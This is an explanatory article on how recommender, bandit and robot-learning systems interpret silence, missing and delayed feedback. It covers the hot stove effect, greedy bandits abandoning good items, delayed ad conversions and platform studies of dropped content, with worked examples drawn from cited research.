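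COACH worked on a real robot, which one of the researchers trained to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The robot made about 30 decisions per second, so nearly all of them got no individual response. Treating silence as "carry on" stops gaps in feedback from erasing what the robot has learned, but it leaves a mistake in place if the trainer doesn't notice it.

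### Silence as approval

Some systems count silence as a "yes". This makes most sense when people object easily and reliably, as they may do without trying if a machine reads their brain activity. Within half a second of a person seeing a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can often detect a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews systems that use this response to train robots. Some designers treat the absence of an error signal as no feedback, while others treat it as approval, which Poole and Lee compare to the presumption of innocence. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to pick the middle one of five objects. It received a reward of −0.5 or −1, depending on how serious the error was, when the system detected an error signal, and +1 when it picked correctly and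 the system detected none.

The detectors' average accuracy was 67% in one study that Poole and Lee describe and 73% in another. Suppose a detector is right 73% of the time for both good and bad actions. The likelihood ratio of silence is then 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, which makes silence much more informative than a missing "like". But if only 20% of a beginner robot's actions are correct, 60% of those that draw no error signal will still be wrong. The robot can still learn if it tries each action many times, because correct actions earn the +1 more often than incorrect ones. It can't learn this way if the person looks away, because every action then earns the +1.

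More recent work applies a similar idea to people who supervise a robot and take over when it goes wrong. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that a person who doesn't step in is indicating that the robot is doing well enough. They don't treat every silence alike, though. In their model, the probability that a person intervenes is

Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

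where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. If the person's action is better by 1 on the model's scale, they step in 84% of the time when c is 0 but only 16% of the time when c is 2. Silence is therefore weak evidence of approval when intervening is a nuisance. The stakes matter as well, since people are quicker to stop a robot that is about to knock over a glass jar than a plastic one.

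In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or outperformed five other methods, including some that ignored the periods without interventions. The simulated supervisors followed MILE's model of when people intervene, which gave it an advantage. One of the five, RLIF, gives the robot a negative reward when a person intervenes and zero otherwise. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that RLIF works well when interventions are highly informative but gets worse as they become less so.

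Real supervisors may not judge each action separately. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses records of human interventions and finds that the robot's actions, relative to the best available action, were about as good when people took over as when they didn't. The takeovers differed in that the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. A supervisor's silence may therefore mean that the task has been going reasonably well for a while, and reveal little about whether the robot's latest move was good.

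## How does one wrong "no" cut off the data that would correct it?

A system that would rank items correctly with enough data can still stop showing a good one after a short run of bad luck. In the video service example, the new item A gets likes on 2% of its showings and the established item B on 1%, but a few early viewers who don't respond can lower A's estimate so far that the greedy rule stops showing it.

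### How long a trial does a new item need?

Suppose the service shows A to 20 people and then lets the greedy rule choose. Each viewer has a 98% chance of pressing nothing, so there is a 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%, chance that A gets no likes and the greedy rule never shows it again.

It takes 149 showings to bring the chance of no likes below 5%. Even that isn't enough to protect A, because one like in 149 showings is a rate of only 0.67%, still below B's.

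| Trial showings | Chance that A gets no likes | Chance that A ends the trial below B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 67% |
| 149 | 5% | 20% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 3% |

A would get another turn if B's rate later fell below 0.67%. B has already been shown 10,000 times, and if its true rate is 1%, the chance of this ever happening is less than one in a trillion.

A can still be dropped after it passes the trial. One like in 20 showings gives it an estimate of 5%, so the greedy rule picks it, but each later viewer who doesn't press like lowers the estimate. If the next 81 viewers all press nothing, A has one like in 101 showings and the rule switches to B. If B's estimate stays at 1%, the chance that A's estimate ever falls below it is about 74% with a 20-showing trial and 32% with a 149-showing trial.

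### The hot stove effect

The greedy rule does correct overestimates caused by early luck. A new item that earns likes on only 0.5% of its showings might happen to get one in its first 20. Its estimate is then 5%, so the service keeps showing it, and the extra showings bring the estimate down until B overtakes it. An underestimate isn't corrected this way because the service stops collecting data about the item.

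Researchers who study learning call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. It applies to people as well as software. For example, if shoppers avoid products with bad reviews, those products get few new reviews, and the bad reviews stay prominent.

Early work on the effect assumed that a bad experience makes the learner avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that trying it less often is enough. In the simplest version, a learner observes k payoffs from an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If their average is above a cutoff c, the learner takes a large second sample of h payoffs, and otherwise a small one of l payoffs. The learner then averages everything.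 Since the true mean is zero, the expected value of that average is also its average error:

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e<sup>−c²k/(2σ²)</sup>

The average error is negative whenever h is larger than l, and it becomes more negative as the gap widens. In Denrell's example, the learner samples two payoffs, then ten more after a good start or one more after a bad one (k = 2, h = 10, l = 1, σ = 1, c = 0). The average error is then −0.141.

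This happens because the two samples dilute the first impression by different amounts. Good and bad starts are equally common and average +0.56 and −0.56. After a good start, the first two payoffs are only 2 of the 12 in the final record, so the +0.56 shrinks to 0.09. After a bad start they are 2 of 3, so the −0.56 shrinks only to −0.38. The mean of 0.09 and −0.38 is about −0.14. About 37% of learners with a good start finish with an average below zero, while only about 20% of those with a bad start finish above it. Denrell reports that 58.7% of all averages finish too low.

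The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on having just two sample sizes. Denrell proves that the final average is too low, in expectation, whenever the second sample gets larger as the first average gets higher. Let w be the first sample's share of the final record. The second sample is unbiased whatever its size, so the expected final average works out as

true mean + Cov(w, first average)

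where the covariance measures how the two quantities vary together. A high first average leads to a large second sample and so to a small w. The covariance is therefore negative. A learner who investigated bad starts more thoroughly than good ones would have the opposite bias and overestimate.

For the video service, the theorem means that cutting back on an item distorts its estimate, but this is still better than cutting the item off. Suppose the service gives A 1,000 more showings if its first 20 earned a like and 100 more if they didn't. A's estimated rate then averages 2.08% after a good start and 1.67% after a bad one, or 1.80% overall, which is below the true 2%. But in about 60% of the bad starts, A's estimated rate is back above B's 1% after those 100 showings, whereas under the greedy rule it never recovers.

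### The bias in the records

This bias also affects later analyses of the service's data. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that, under common rules that favour arms with better results so far, each arm's average at a fixed time is at or below its true mean in expectation. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can become positive if the analyst uses the results to pick an arm or decide when to stop. A service that reports the like rate of its top-ranked video is likely to overstate it, because luck helped put that video at the top.

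Rules that explore have a smaller bias, but it fades slowly. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) studies rules such as UCB1, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to arms it has tried less often. Measured in standard errors, the downward bias under UCB1 shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million reduces it by only about 30%. This rate applies to every arm except a single best one, whose bias is smaller. The paper also finds that rules that explore more have less bias but earn less reward.

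### Does it help to know how little you have seen?

A simple average doesn't reflect whether it was calculated from two payoffs or two thousand. A Bayesian learner accounts for the amount of evidence by starting with a prior, a distribution of how good options usually are, and moving away from it only as far as the evidence justifies.

Denrell tests this with many learners, each facing an option whose true value is drawn from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Each learner observes two payoffs, then either ten more or one more, as before. Their final beliefs average exactly zero, the correct value. Because the learners update correctly, each one's belief after the first two payoffs is already its best forecast of its later belief. If a learner expected the next payoffs to raise its belief, it would have raised it already. The size of the next sample therefore can't raise or lower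 beliefs on average.

Most learners are nevertheless too pessimistic. When individual payoffs also have a variance of 1, 53.4% of learners end up believing their option is worse than average, although only half of the options are. With a variance of 5, the figure is 57.7%. This is compatible with the previous result because the pessimistic learners, though more numerous, have less data, so their beliefs stay closer to the prior and are less extreme than those of learners with good starts.

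A Bayesian video service with a good prior could have estimates that are right on average across its catalogue, while rating more than half of its new videos as below average. Being right on average doesn't give any particular video another chance, because a service that always shows the video with the highest expected rate collects no data on the others.

### Why the greedy rule can stay wrong forever

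The greedy rule never goes back to the better arm if two events both happen. First, the better arm's trial results average less than some level set slightly below the worse arm's true mean. This can happen in any trial of limited length. Second, the worse arm's average stays above that level forever. This is also possible, because its average settles near its true mean as the data accumulate, so if it avoids a bad run early on, it may never fall that far. The two events involve different arms and are independent, so the chance of both is the product of their probabilities, which is greater than zero.

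*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two arms that have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and are each tried once. The better arm fails its trial with probability 0.1 and the worse arm succeeds with probability 0.1, so the greedy rule gets stuck on the worse arm at least 1% of the time. When it does, it loses an average of 0.8 successes per round, which makes the average loss over all cases at least 0.008 per round. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. The greedy rule's expected regret grows in proportion to time, whereas a good exploring algorithm's grows only with the logarithm of time.

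Longer trials may not remove the 1% risk, because the better arm can be lost without failing every trial. If it succeeds half the time, the chance that it fails 20 trials in a row is about one in a million, but it only has to fall behind and stay there. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the gap between the arms is smaller than about 1/√N, where N is the number of trials per arm, the chance of permanent failure is at least a constant times 1/√N. Making the trial four times as long only halves this minimum.

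The gap between the arms, μ₁ − μ₂, determines how long a trial needs to be. The lower bound in the 2023 paper also contains the factor e<sup>−O(N(μ₁ − μ₂)²)</sup>, which is close to zero once N is much larger than 1/(μ₁ − μ₂)². Telling apart two videos with nearly equal like rates therefore takes a very long trial, though confusing them does little harm. The theorem assumes that success rates aren't close to 0 or 1, so it gives no useful figure for like rates of 1% or 2%. For those rates, it is better to calculate the probabilities directly, as for A and B.

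The paper describes the greedy rule as a crowd of customers, each of whom reads all the earlier reviews and picks the product with the best average. Pessimistic customers, who mark a product down because it has few reviews, cause the same kind of failure at a similar rate, so a service that discounts the ratings of little-seen items as a precaution could expect no protection from it. Even a small share of optimists, who mark such products up, can greatly reduce the losses.

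Customers might also explore for their own benefit, since someone who plans to buy coffee several times has a reason to try two brands. In their 2026 paper, Banihashem and colleagues model users who each make a fixed number of decisions and plan them perfectly. With two options and a small cost for each choice, there is still a positive probability that users stop choosing the better option. Each user learns only as much as is worthwhile for a few decisions, and once an option's record looks bad enough, no one has a reason to try it again.

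### Would it help to ignore silence?

The service could stop counting silence as a "no" and react only to likes. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) analyse such a rule in *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?*, using the example of an investment fund shared by two traders. The rule works the same way for two videos. The service picks one at random, with each video's chance equal to its current share of the showings. If the viewer likes the video, its share moves a fraction γ of the way towards 100%. If the viewer does nothing, the shares stay the same.

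The worse video can still end up with the whole audience. If γ is constant, the probability of this is at least

(1 − x)<sup>1/(pγ)</sup>

where x is the better video's starting share and p is the worse video's like rate. Since silence changes nothing, only the ratio between the two like rates affects which video wins, and the bound for rates of 2% and 1% can be calculated as if they were 100% and 50%. If A starts with 10% of the showings and γ is 0.1, it loses its entire audience with a probability of at least 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%.

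The rule can fail in this way without misreading silence, because it acts too quickly on what it has learned. The video with more showings has more opportunities to earn likes, and each like brings it more showings. Lamberton and colleagues prove that the rule never fails in this way if γ shrinks at a suitable speed, for example if it is 1/(n + 1) at the nth showing. Each later like then changes the shares less, so neither video can take over the audience before the other has had a fair chance.

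### When does the greedy rule fail?

So far, data on one item have revealed nothing about another. In practice, a service often knows something about how its items are related, and this can keep the greedy rule from getting stuck on the worse item. If the service somehow knew that the like rates of A and B added up to 3%, it could show only B, learn that B's rate is 1%, and infer that A's is 2%.

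Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly which problems are safe. They assume that the system has a finite list of possible worlds, each of which specifies the mean reward of every arm, and that one of them is the real one. The greedy rule picks the world that best fits its data and chooses the best arm in that world. What can trap it is a decoy, another world on the list that meets two conditions:

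- The best arm in the decoy world is not the best arm in the real one.
- That arm has the same mean reward in both worlds.

Suppose A actually earns likes on 2% of its showings and B on 1%. In a decoy, a false picture of the world, B still earns 1% but A earns only 0.5%. A service that relies on the decoy shows only B. B earns likes at the 1% rate the decoy predicts, so the service never gets the data that would correct its estimate for A.

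Slivkins and colleagues prove that if there is no decoy, the greedy rule's regret grows at most logarithmically. If there is one, then after a single trial of each arm the rule has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of choosing the decoy's best arm in every later round. The greedy rule's success on problems without a decoy is little reason to favour it, because almost any sensible algorithm succeeds on them.

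Similarities between items don't usually remove the decoys. Suppose that a video's score depends on two characteristics. Cooking adds 0.6 and any other topic subtracts 0.6, while being short adds 0.2 and being long subtracts 0.2. Short cooking videos are the best, with a score of 0.8. A service that shows only long cooking videos observes a score of 0.4. It would observe the same score if cooking added 0.2 and being long added another 0.2, in which case long cooking videos would be the best. The service could therefore go on showing them forever without getting evidence against its mistake. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all problems in which scores add up like this, and for almost all those in which the system's only information is that similar items have similar rewards.

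### When does it do well?

Differences between viewers can replace exploration. If the best video depends on who is watching, the greedy rule shows different videos to different people and learns from all of them. Slivkins and colleagues prove that this is enough when the expected reward is a weighted sum of characteristics that describe the match between viewer and video, and those characteristics vary enough between viewers. Whichever videos the service shows, it can then learn every weight from viewers' reactions, including the weights that determine how good the neglected videos are.

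Variety among viewers helps less with an unusual item. If a video has a characteristic that no other video shares, reactions to other videos give no information about that characteristic's weight. In one of the paper's examples, the system estimates such a weight as −1 when it is really +1. It never picks the item, even though the item is the best one for every viewer, and reactions to other items can't correct the error. Variety among viewers is also not enough if the system can rely only on similar viewers reacting similarly to similar items, without a formula connecting them.

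Having many options helps in a different way. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which the number of arms, k, is at least the square root of the number of rounds, T (at least a thousand arms for a million rounds). If each reward is 0 or 1 and enough of the arms are nearly perfect, the greedy rule's regret is at most about the larger of k and T/k, ignoring logarithmic factors. The k term is the regret from trying every arm once. The T/k term is roughly the regret from settling for whichever good arm the rule hasn't dropped, and it falls as the number of arms grows because there are more good ones to choose from. When k is close to √T, no algorithm can do much better.

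The greedy rule also did well in simulations. Bayati and colleagues took 8,000 rounds of data from a letter-recognition dataset and generated artificial rewards for 300 arms. A greedy rule that used only a random subset of the arms lost less reward than two leading exploration algorithms, which spent too long checking mediocre arms. With only eight arms, the greedy rule did much worse.

Jedor and colleagues prove a more general bound that doesn't depend on where the arms come from. If N of the K arms are within ε of the best, the greedy rule's regret after T rounds is at most

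T e<sup>−Nε²/2</sup> + 3εT + 6K/ε + Σ(gaps)

The first term covers the risk that all N good arms have bad luck, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. The second is the loss from settling for an arm that is nearly the best. The third is the loss from playing worse arms before their averages fall, and the last is the loss from trying each arm once. An arm's gap is the difference between its mean and the best mean. The bound works best over short periods, when there isn't enough time for careful exploration to help, as might be the case for a news site whose articles are out of date by the evening. Jedor and colleagues also cite a large empirical comparison of algorithms for problems with varied contexts, in which the greedy rule came a close second.

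### What about the item that was dropped?

These successes concern the total reward, which can be high even if the system abandons most of its good items. Suppose the video service has ten new items as good as A and gives each of them 20 trial showings. On average, nearly seven of the ten get no likes. But the service ends up with B only if all ten eventually fall below 1%. Each has a 74% chance of doing so, which makes the chance that all ten do about 5%. Viewers almost always get a video as good as A, so there is little sign that anything has gone wrong.

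Bayati and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. When the greedy rule drops an arm after poor results, it has probably kept another one much like it. This gives the owner of a service good reason not to worry, but it doesn't help the person who made the dropped video. It also does little for viewers who wanted that particular video, because a substitute that is equally popular overall may not suit them.

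The stakes are higher when the items are people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a hiring platform on which the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate's profile. The platform may treat this as a sign of a weak candidate and stop showing the profile, though the recruiters may have had other reasons for not clicking. Its customers may not notice, because the platform can still fill its search results with good candidates.

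Hedden and Raghavan ask whether it matters if everyone relies on one such system. They simulated 1,000 people who chose in turn between two options, always taking the one with the better record. In some runs everyone shared one record, and in others separate groups each kept their own. With more groups, the combined data more often identified the better option. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that separate records do better than a shared one if the process runs for long enough, because an option that is unlucky in one group can still succeed in another.

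The advantage comes from the extra trials, not from separation itself. If three video services each gave A their own 20-showing trial, the chance that it got no likes at all would be about 30%, compared with 67% for one service. The chance would be the same 30% if a single service gave it all 60 showings. In a second simulation, firms hired repeatedly from a pool of 100 candidates, and no two firms could hire the same person in the same round. This forced some firms to try candidates further down the list, but separate systems still lost less reward than a shared system that started with as much data as one of them. A shared system that started with as much data as all of them combined did better still.

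Hedden and Raghavan don't regard the problem as inevitable, since large platforms such as Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some results that don't look like the best. They also point out that recruiters who sometimes ignore the rankings produce information that the platform wouldn't otherwise have. For example, a recruiter who meets an overlooked candidate at a careers fair can learn whether the candidate is suitable, which the platform had stopped testing.

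## What happens when the answer is late rather than absent?

Some people who haven't responded yet will respond later. An advertiser gains as much from a purchase three days after a click as from one three minutes after it, but a system that trains on the click before the purchase happens will treat the click as negative feedback. Waiting would prevent the error, but the model would then learn only from older data.

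### Waiting or staying up to date

A waiting window is the time a system allows for a response before it labels a case and trains on it. *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) reports how long conversions, such as purchases, took to follow ad clicks in two public datasets. In the Criteo dataset, which counts conversions for 30 days, 60% of them came within a day of the click, 80% within a week and 90% within two weeks. In the Tencent dataset, 73% came within an hour and 95% within a day.

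Advertising can change faster than that. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the conversion rate on the shopping app Taobao drops sharply between midnight and 4 a.m., which a model updated once a day can't follow. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reported that at Twitter, even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do serious damage.

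### Why new campaigns look worst

Suppose that 4% of clicks on an ad lead to a purchase, and that the delay between click and purchase follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten hours. The share of eventual purchases that arrive within t hours of the click is then F(t) = 1 − e<sup>−t/10</sup>.

| Hours since the click | Purchases that have arrived | Apparent purchase rate | Chance that a silent click still leads to a purchase |
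|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.38% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 91% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 48 | 99% | 4.0% | 0.03% |

The last column uses the earlier formula for silent viewers, p(1 − r)/(1 − pr), with F(t) in place of the response rate r. An hour of silence is very weak evidence, since it lowers the chance of a purchase only from 4% to 3.6%.

The problem is harder to see in old campaigns because most of their clicks have had time to produce purchases. An ad with a true purchase rate of 3% has a measured rate of 2.96% after 30 days of steady clicks. A new ad with a true rate of 4% has a measured rate of 2.5% after its first day. Its measured rate would pass the older ad's after about 38 hours of steady clicks.

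A greedy rule would stop showing the new ad before then. But purchases from earlier clicks would keep arriving, so the ad's measured rate would rise towards 4% and the rule could return to it. Lateness alone therefore needn't deprive an ad of data permanently. It can if the system ignores late purchases, or if the ad received so few clicks that none led to a purchase. The campaign may also end before the ad's measured rate recovers.

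### Recording a "no" first

Ktena and colleagues studied a system at Twitter that didn't wait to see whether a user would click an ad. Each time Twitter showed an ad, the model immediately received a negative example. If the user later clicked, the model received the same example again, labeled positive, but the original negative stayed in the data.

With a true click rate of 4%, 1,000 showings produce 1,000 negatives and 40 positives, so the observed rate is 40/1,040, or 3.85%. In general, a true rate p produces an observed rate b, where

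b = p/(1 + p), and therefore p = b/(1 − b)

One remedy is to train the model as usual and convert its predictions with the second formula. Another is to reweight the training examples, multiplying the loss on positives by 1 + p and the loss on negatives by (1 − p)(1 + p). In the example, the 40 positives count as 41.6 and the 1,000 negatives as 998.4, which restores the rate of 4%. The true p is unknown, so the method uses the model's current prediction, and Ktena and colleagues show that training still moves the prediction towards the true rate. They also tried a loss from research on learning from positive and unlabelled data, which cancels the earlier negative label when a click arrives.

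The researchers trained a neural network on 668 million showings of video ads and tested it on the next day's data. They then ran each version on 1% of Twitter's traffic for a week. The table gives accuracy as the percentage reduction in prediction error (cross-entropy) compared with always predicting the average click rate. Revenue and click rate are relative to the naive version, which uses uncorrected data.

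| Method | Accuracy, offline | Accuracy, online | Revenue per thousand requests | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 7.8% | 7.7% | 100 | 100 |
| Cancel the earlier "no" | 13.6% | 12.3% | 137 | 119 |
| Reweight | 13.5% | 13.4% | 155 | 123 |
| Convert the predictions | 13.6% | 13.4% | 154 | 123 |

The version that cancelled the earlier "no" became unstable after two days, so its online results cover only the time before that.

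### What explains the 55% gain?

The formula predicts almost no distortion when clicks are rare. A true rate of 1% becomes 0.99%. Converting the predictions also keeps a model's predicted click rates in the same order, because b/(1 − b) always rises with b.

The errors that Ktena and colleagues report suggest that as many as a third of the ad showings in their offline test were positive, although they say that users click on only a small fraction of ads. If a third were positive, the naive model would learn a positive rate of 25% instead of 33%.

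The distortion is also larger for ads with higher click rates, which can change which ad wins an auction. Suppose one advertiser pays $1 per click for an ad with a 50% click rate, and another pays $4 for an ad with a 10% click rate. The expected revenue per showing is 50 cents for the first ad and 40 cents for the second. The naive model estimates the click rates at 33% and 9.1%, so the expected revenue appears to be 33 cents for the first ad and 36 cents for the second.

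A later comparison partly supports this explanation. *Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) tested the methods on Criteo data in which 23% of clicks led to a conversion. It measured how much of the gap each method closed between a model with no recent data and an ideal one that knew every outcome immediately. Reweighting barely improved the ranking of clicks, closing 77.1% of the gap compared with 76.8% for the naive method. But it made the predicted probabilities much more accurate, closing 93% of that gap compared with 73%. Converting the predictions made them less accurate than the naive method's on these data.

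The Twitter experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A 23% higher click rate accounts for less than half of the extra revenue, and the rest must have come from more ads per request or more revenue per click. The experiment also didn't account for advertisers' budgets, which could limit the gain in normal use. Each version learned mostly from ads that Twitter's existing model had chosen, so the result is little evidence about data starvation.

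Neither reweighting nor conversion adjusts for how long ago a showing happened, so a campaign in its first minutes still looks worse than it is. Li, Pan and colleagues compared these methods with waiting, and waiting did better on all three datasets if they chose the window well. Only their own method, which combines predictions from several windows, beat waiting.

### Modelling the delay

Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) introduced an influential way to use the age of a click. It trains two models together. One estimates the probability p that a click will ever lead to a conversion, and the other estimates the rate λ at which conversions arrive, so that the average delay is 1/λ. The likelihoods of the two possible observations are:

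- a conversion after a delay d: pλe<sup>−λd</sup>
- no conversion after a time e: 1 − p + pe<sup>−λe</sup>

The second expression adds the probability that the person will never convert to the probability that they will convert later. A recent click without a conversion therefore hardly affects the estimate of p, while an old one counts almost fully as a "no". Both p and λ can depend on the user and the ad, which matters because a single exponential distribution fits the Criteo data badly. An exponential with 60% of conversions in the first day would have 99.8% within a week, but the actual figure is 80%.

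Wang, Carrion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback*, built a similar model into a bandit that the retailer JD.com uses to choose between versions of an ad. The bandit estimates the purchase rate by dividing purchases by clicks, after multiplying each click by the share of its expected purchases that should have arrived so far. In the ten-hour example, 1,000 one-hour-old clicks count as 95. About 3.8 purchases should have arrived, and 3.8/95 gives the correct rate of 4%.

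This corrects the average error but doesn't supply the missing data. With only about four purchases, the estimate could easily be wrong by two percentage points. But since the bandit counts only 95 clicks, it treats the estimate as uncertain and is more likely to keep showing the ad.

In simulations with conversion rates of 30% to 50%, this bandit found the best of three ads much sooner than one that counted every click without a conversion so far as a failure. In its first use by an advertiser, a phone manufacturer compared a dark and a light version of an ad for about three weeks. At the end, the uncorrected conversion rate was still far too low, while the corrected rate was close to the final result. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how many extra sales the correction produced.

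### Confirming the "no"

Gu and colleagues at Alibaba developed a system that waits 15 minutes after each click, trains on the click with its current label, and trains on it again once the final label is available. Every click therefore appears twice in the training data, whether or not it leads to a purchase. Twitter's method repeats only the positives, which gives ads with high click rates a larger share of the training data.

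If p is the probability that a click leads to a purchase, and l is the probability that it leads to one after the first 15 minutes, the observed purchase rate is p − l/2, because half the copies of clicks with late purchases are wrongly labeled as having no purchase. The system estimates l with a separate model and reweights the examples to correct for this error. On the Criteo data, it closed 90% of the gap in ranking, compared with 77% for Twitter's reweighting.

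In the same test, a model that waited 15 minutes to label each click and never corrected the label ranked clicks worse than one that received no new data at all. On a dataset from Taobao, where more conversions came within 15 minutes, new data improved the ranking even without corrections.

A system can't confirm that a click is a negative until the deadline for counting conversions passes. In the Criteo data, Gu and colleagues found that waiting three days worked about as well as waiting longer. Tejera Vicente and colleagues reduce the delay by dividing the period into shorter windows, each with its own prediction. A click with no conversion after one day can then serve as a negative for the first day, while its label for the rest of the month is still undecided.

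### When feedback has a deadline

Delay harms a bandit algorithm's performance relatively little if every result eventually arrives and the delay doesn't depend on whether the result is good or bad. *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited* (2022) cites methods whose regret bound increases only by an added amount related to the average delay. With purchases, however, the system receives a signal when someone buys but none when someone doesn't.

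*Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017), by Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, studies bandit algorithms that can't observe conversions after a deadline. It assumes that the distribution of delays is known. If that distribution is the same for every ad, the deadline reduces every measured conversion rate by the same proportion. The ranking of the ads stays correct, but the system needs more showings to find it because it observes fewer conversions.

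Different delays can reverse the ranking of two ads. Suppose a laptop ad has a purchase rate of 4% and an average delay of ten hours, while a phone case ad has a rate of 2% and an average delay of two hours. With a one-hour deadline, their measured rates are 0.38% and 0.79%, so the laptop ad ranks second, and collecting more clicks won't correct the error. With a ten-hour deadline, the measured rates are 2.5% and 2.0%, and the laptop ad correctly ranks first.

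*Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2018) presents a later method that works without advance knowledge of the delays. The method counts a missing reward as zero after a deadline and explores more to allow for the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues object that it gives no clear way to choose the deadline and tends to underestimate conversion rates.

Recent theory also covers delays that depend on the result. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) finds that such delays are especially hard for systems that use results from one option to learn about others. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) assumes that the system receives explicit zeros, which conversion data don't contain.

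### The state of the art in 2026

The most complete recent test comes from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, start from the relationship

rate within a short window = rate within a long window × share of conversions that arrive early

From early labels alone, a system can't distinguish an ad that few people respond to from one that people respond to slowly. TWICE therefore learns the delays from late conversions and uses those delays to interpret the labels available after one hour.

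Learning the delays from conversions as they arrive creates another bias. If an ad had a burst of traffic a week ago, many of today's conversions will have a one-week delay, even if most people buy sooner. TWICE corrects for this by estimating how many conversions to expect from clicks of each age.

Li and colleagues compared TWICE with ten earlier methods on Criteo data and on 174 million clicks from their own company. TWICE closed 82% and 73%, respectively, of the gap in ranking between a model that never corrects its one-hour labels and one that knows the final outcomes. The next best method closed 57% and 56%, and Chapelle's original model closed 18% and 9%. In an eight-day test on 10% of traffic, TWICE increased revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%, and the company then adopted it for all traffic. These gains are much smaller than Twitter's, but the system TWICE replaced already corrected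 for delays.

Recent work by Luo and colleagues also models refunds, which can turn a recorded "yes" into a "no" weeks later. They estimate the probability that a customer buys and keeps an item by multiplying the purchase rate by one minus the refund rate. They also find that people who buy more often tend to buy sooner, so modelers can't safely assume that delays are unrelated to conversion rates.

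### People who will never answer

A delay model estimates how many people will eventually respond, which is enough if the response is what the company wants. An advertiser, for example, wants purchases, so someone for whom no purchase is ever recorded is a real "no", unless they bought in a way the system couldn't track.

A "like" is an imperfect sign of satisfaction. If item A's likes arrived days late, a perfect delay model could recover its 2% like rate but not its 50% satisfaction rate, because most satisfied viewers will never press the button.

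## What have large platforms measured?

A company's records contain responses only to items its system showed, so searching them can't reveal the good items the system wrongly dropped. Offline tests of new recommenders use the same records and have the same gap.

A common test hides some of each person's recorded likes and checks which recommender ranks the hidden items highest. Suppose the video service stopped showing item A after 20 viewers pressed nothing. The log has no likes for A from anyone, so a recommender that suggests A to 1,000 people gets no credit, even though 500 of them would be satisfied, and testing on more people doesn't help. A recommender that suggests B will match some hidden likes. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) describes this problem as systematic bias, not just noise. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline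 Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that dividing the same data differently into training and test sets can also substantially change the ranking of recommenders.

### Unused ebooks

Records of use are especially hard to interpret when nobody records what people saw. *Retrievable but Unencountered* gathers figures from four university ebook collections, in which 39% to 93% of titles had no recorded use. The highest figure comes from Hacettepe University in Turkey, which gave readers access to 35,624 ebooks before deciding which to buy. Only 2,462 had any recorded use. The figures don't include how many of the others ever appeared on a reader's screen.

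A title may also look unused because the usage statistics don't include its readers. In one study of 53 promoted ebooks, two of the eleven platforms supplied no data on individual titles, so their titles counted as unused by default.

Libraries may stop renewing titles with no recorded use or rank them lower in search results, which makes them harder to come across. Placement matters, at least for printed books. In a study of about 21,000 books, those at eye level got about 2.3 times as much use inside the library as those on the bottom shelf. If libraries logged each time a title appeared on a screen, they could separate the titles that never appeared from those that readers had a chance to choose, but they still wouldn't know whether anyone had noticed the titles that did appear.

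### Where Pinterest lost its new items

Pinterest, an image-sharing site with over half a billion users, has much more detailed records. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's engineers traced where new items dropped out before reaching users' screens. The system first selects which uploads to index, then retrieves and ranks items from that index. A final layer combines the ranking model's predictions of saves and clicks with other aims, such as variety.

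For each stage, the engineers measured the share of new, little-seen items going in and the chance that such an item survived into the top results. On Related Pins, which suggests images similar to the one a user is viewing, new items got through retrieval about as often as old ones, but the ranking model placed most of them too low to survive. On Search, the losses began at retrieval, which was missing new items relevant to people's searches. The engineers found that such items existed by retrieving far more new items than usual for a sample of searches and scoring their relevance.

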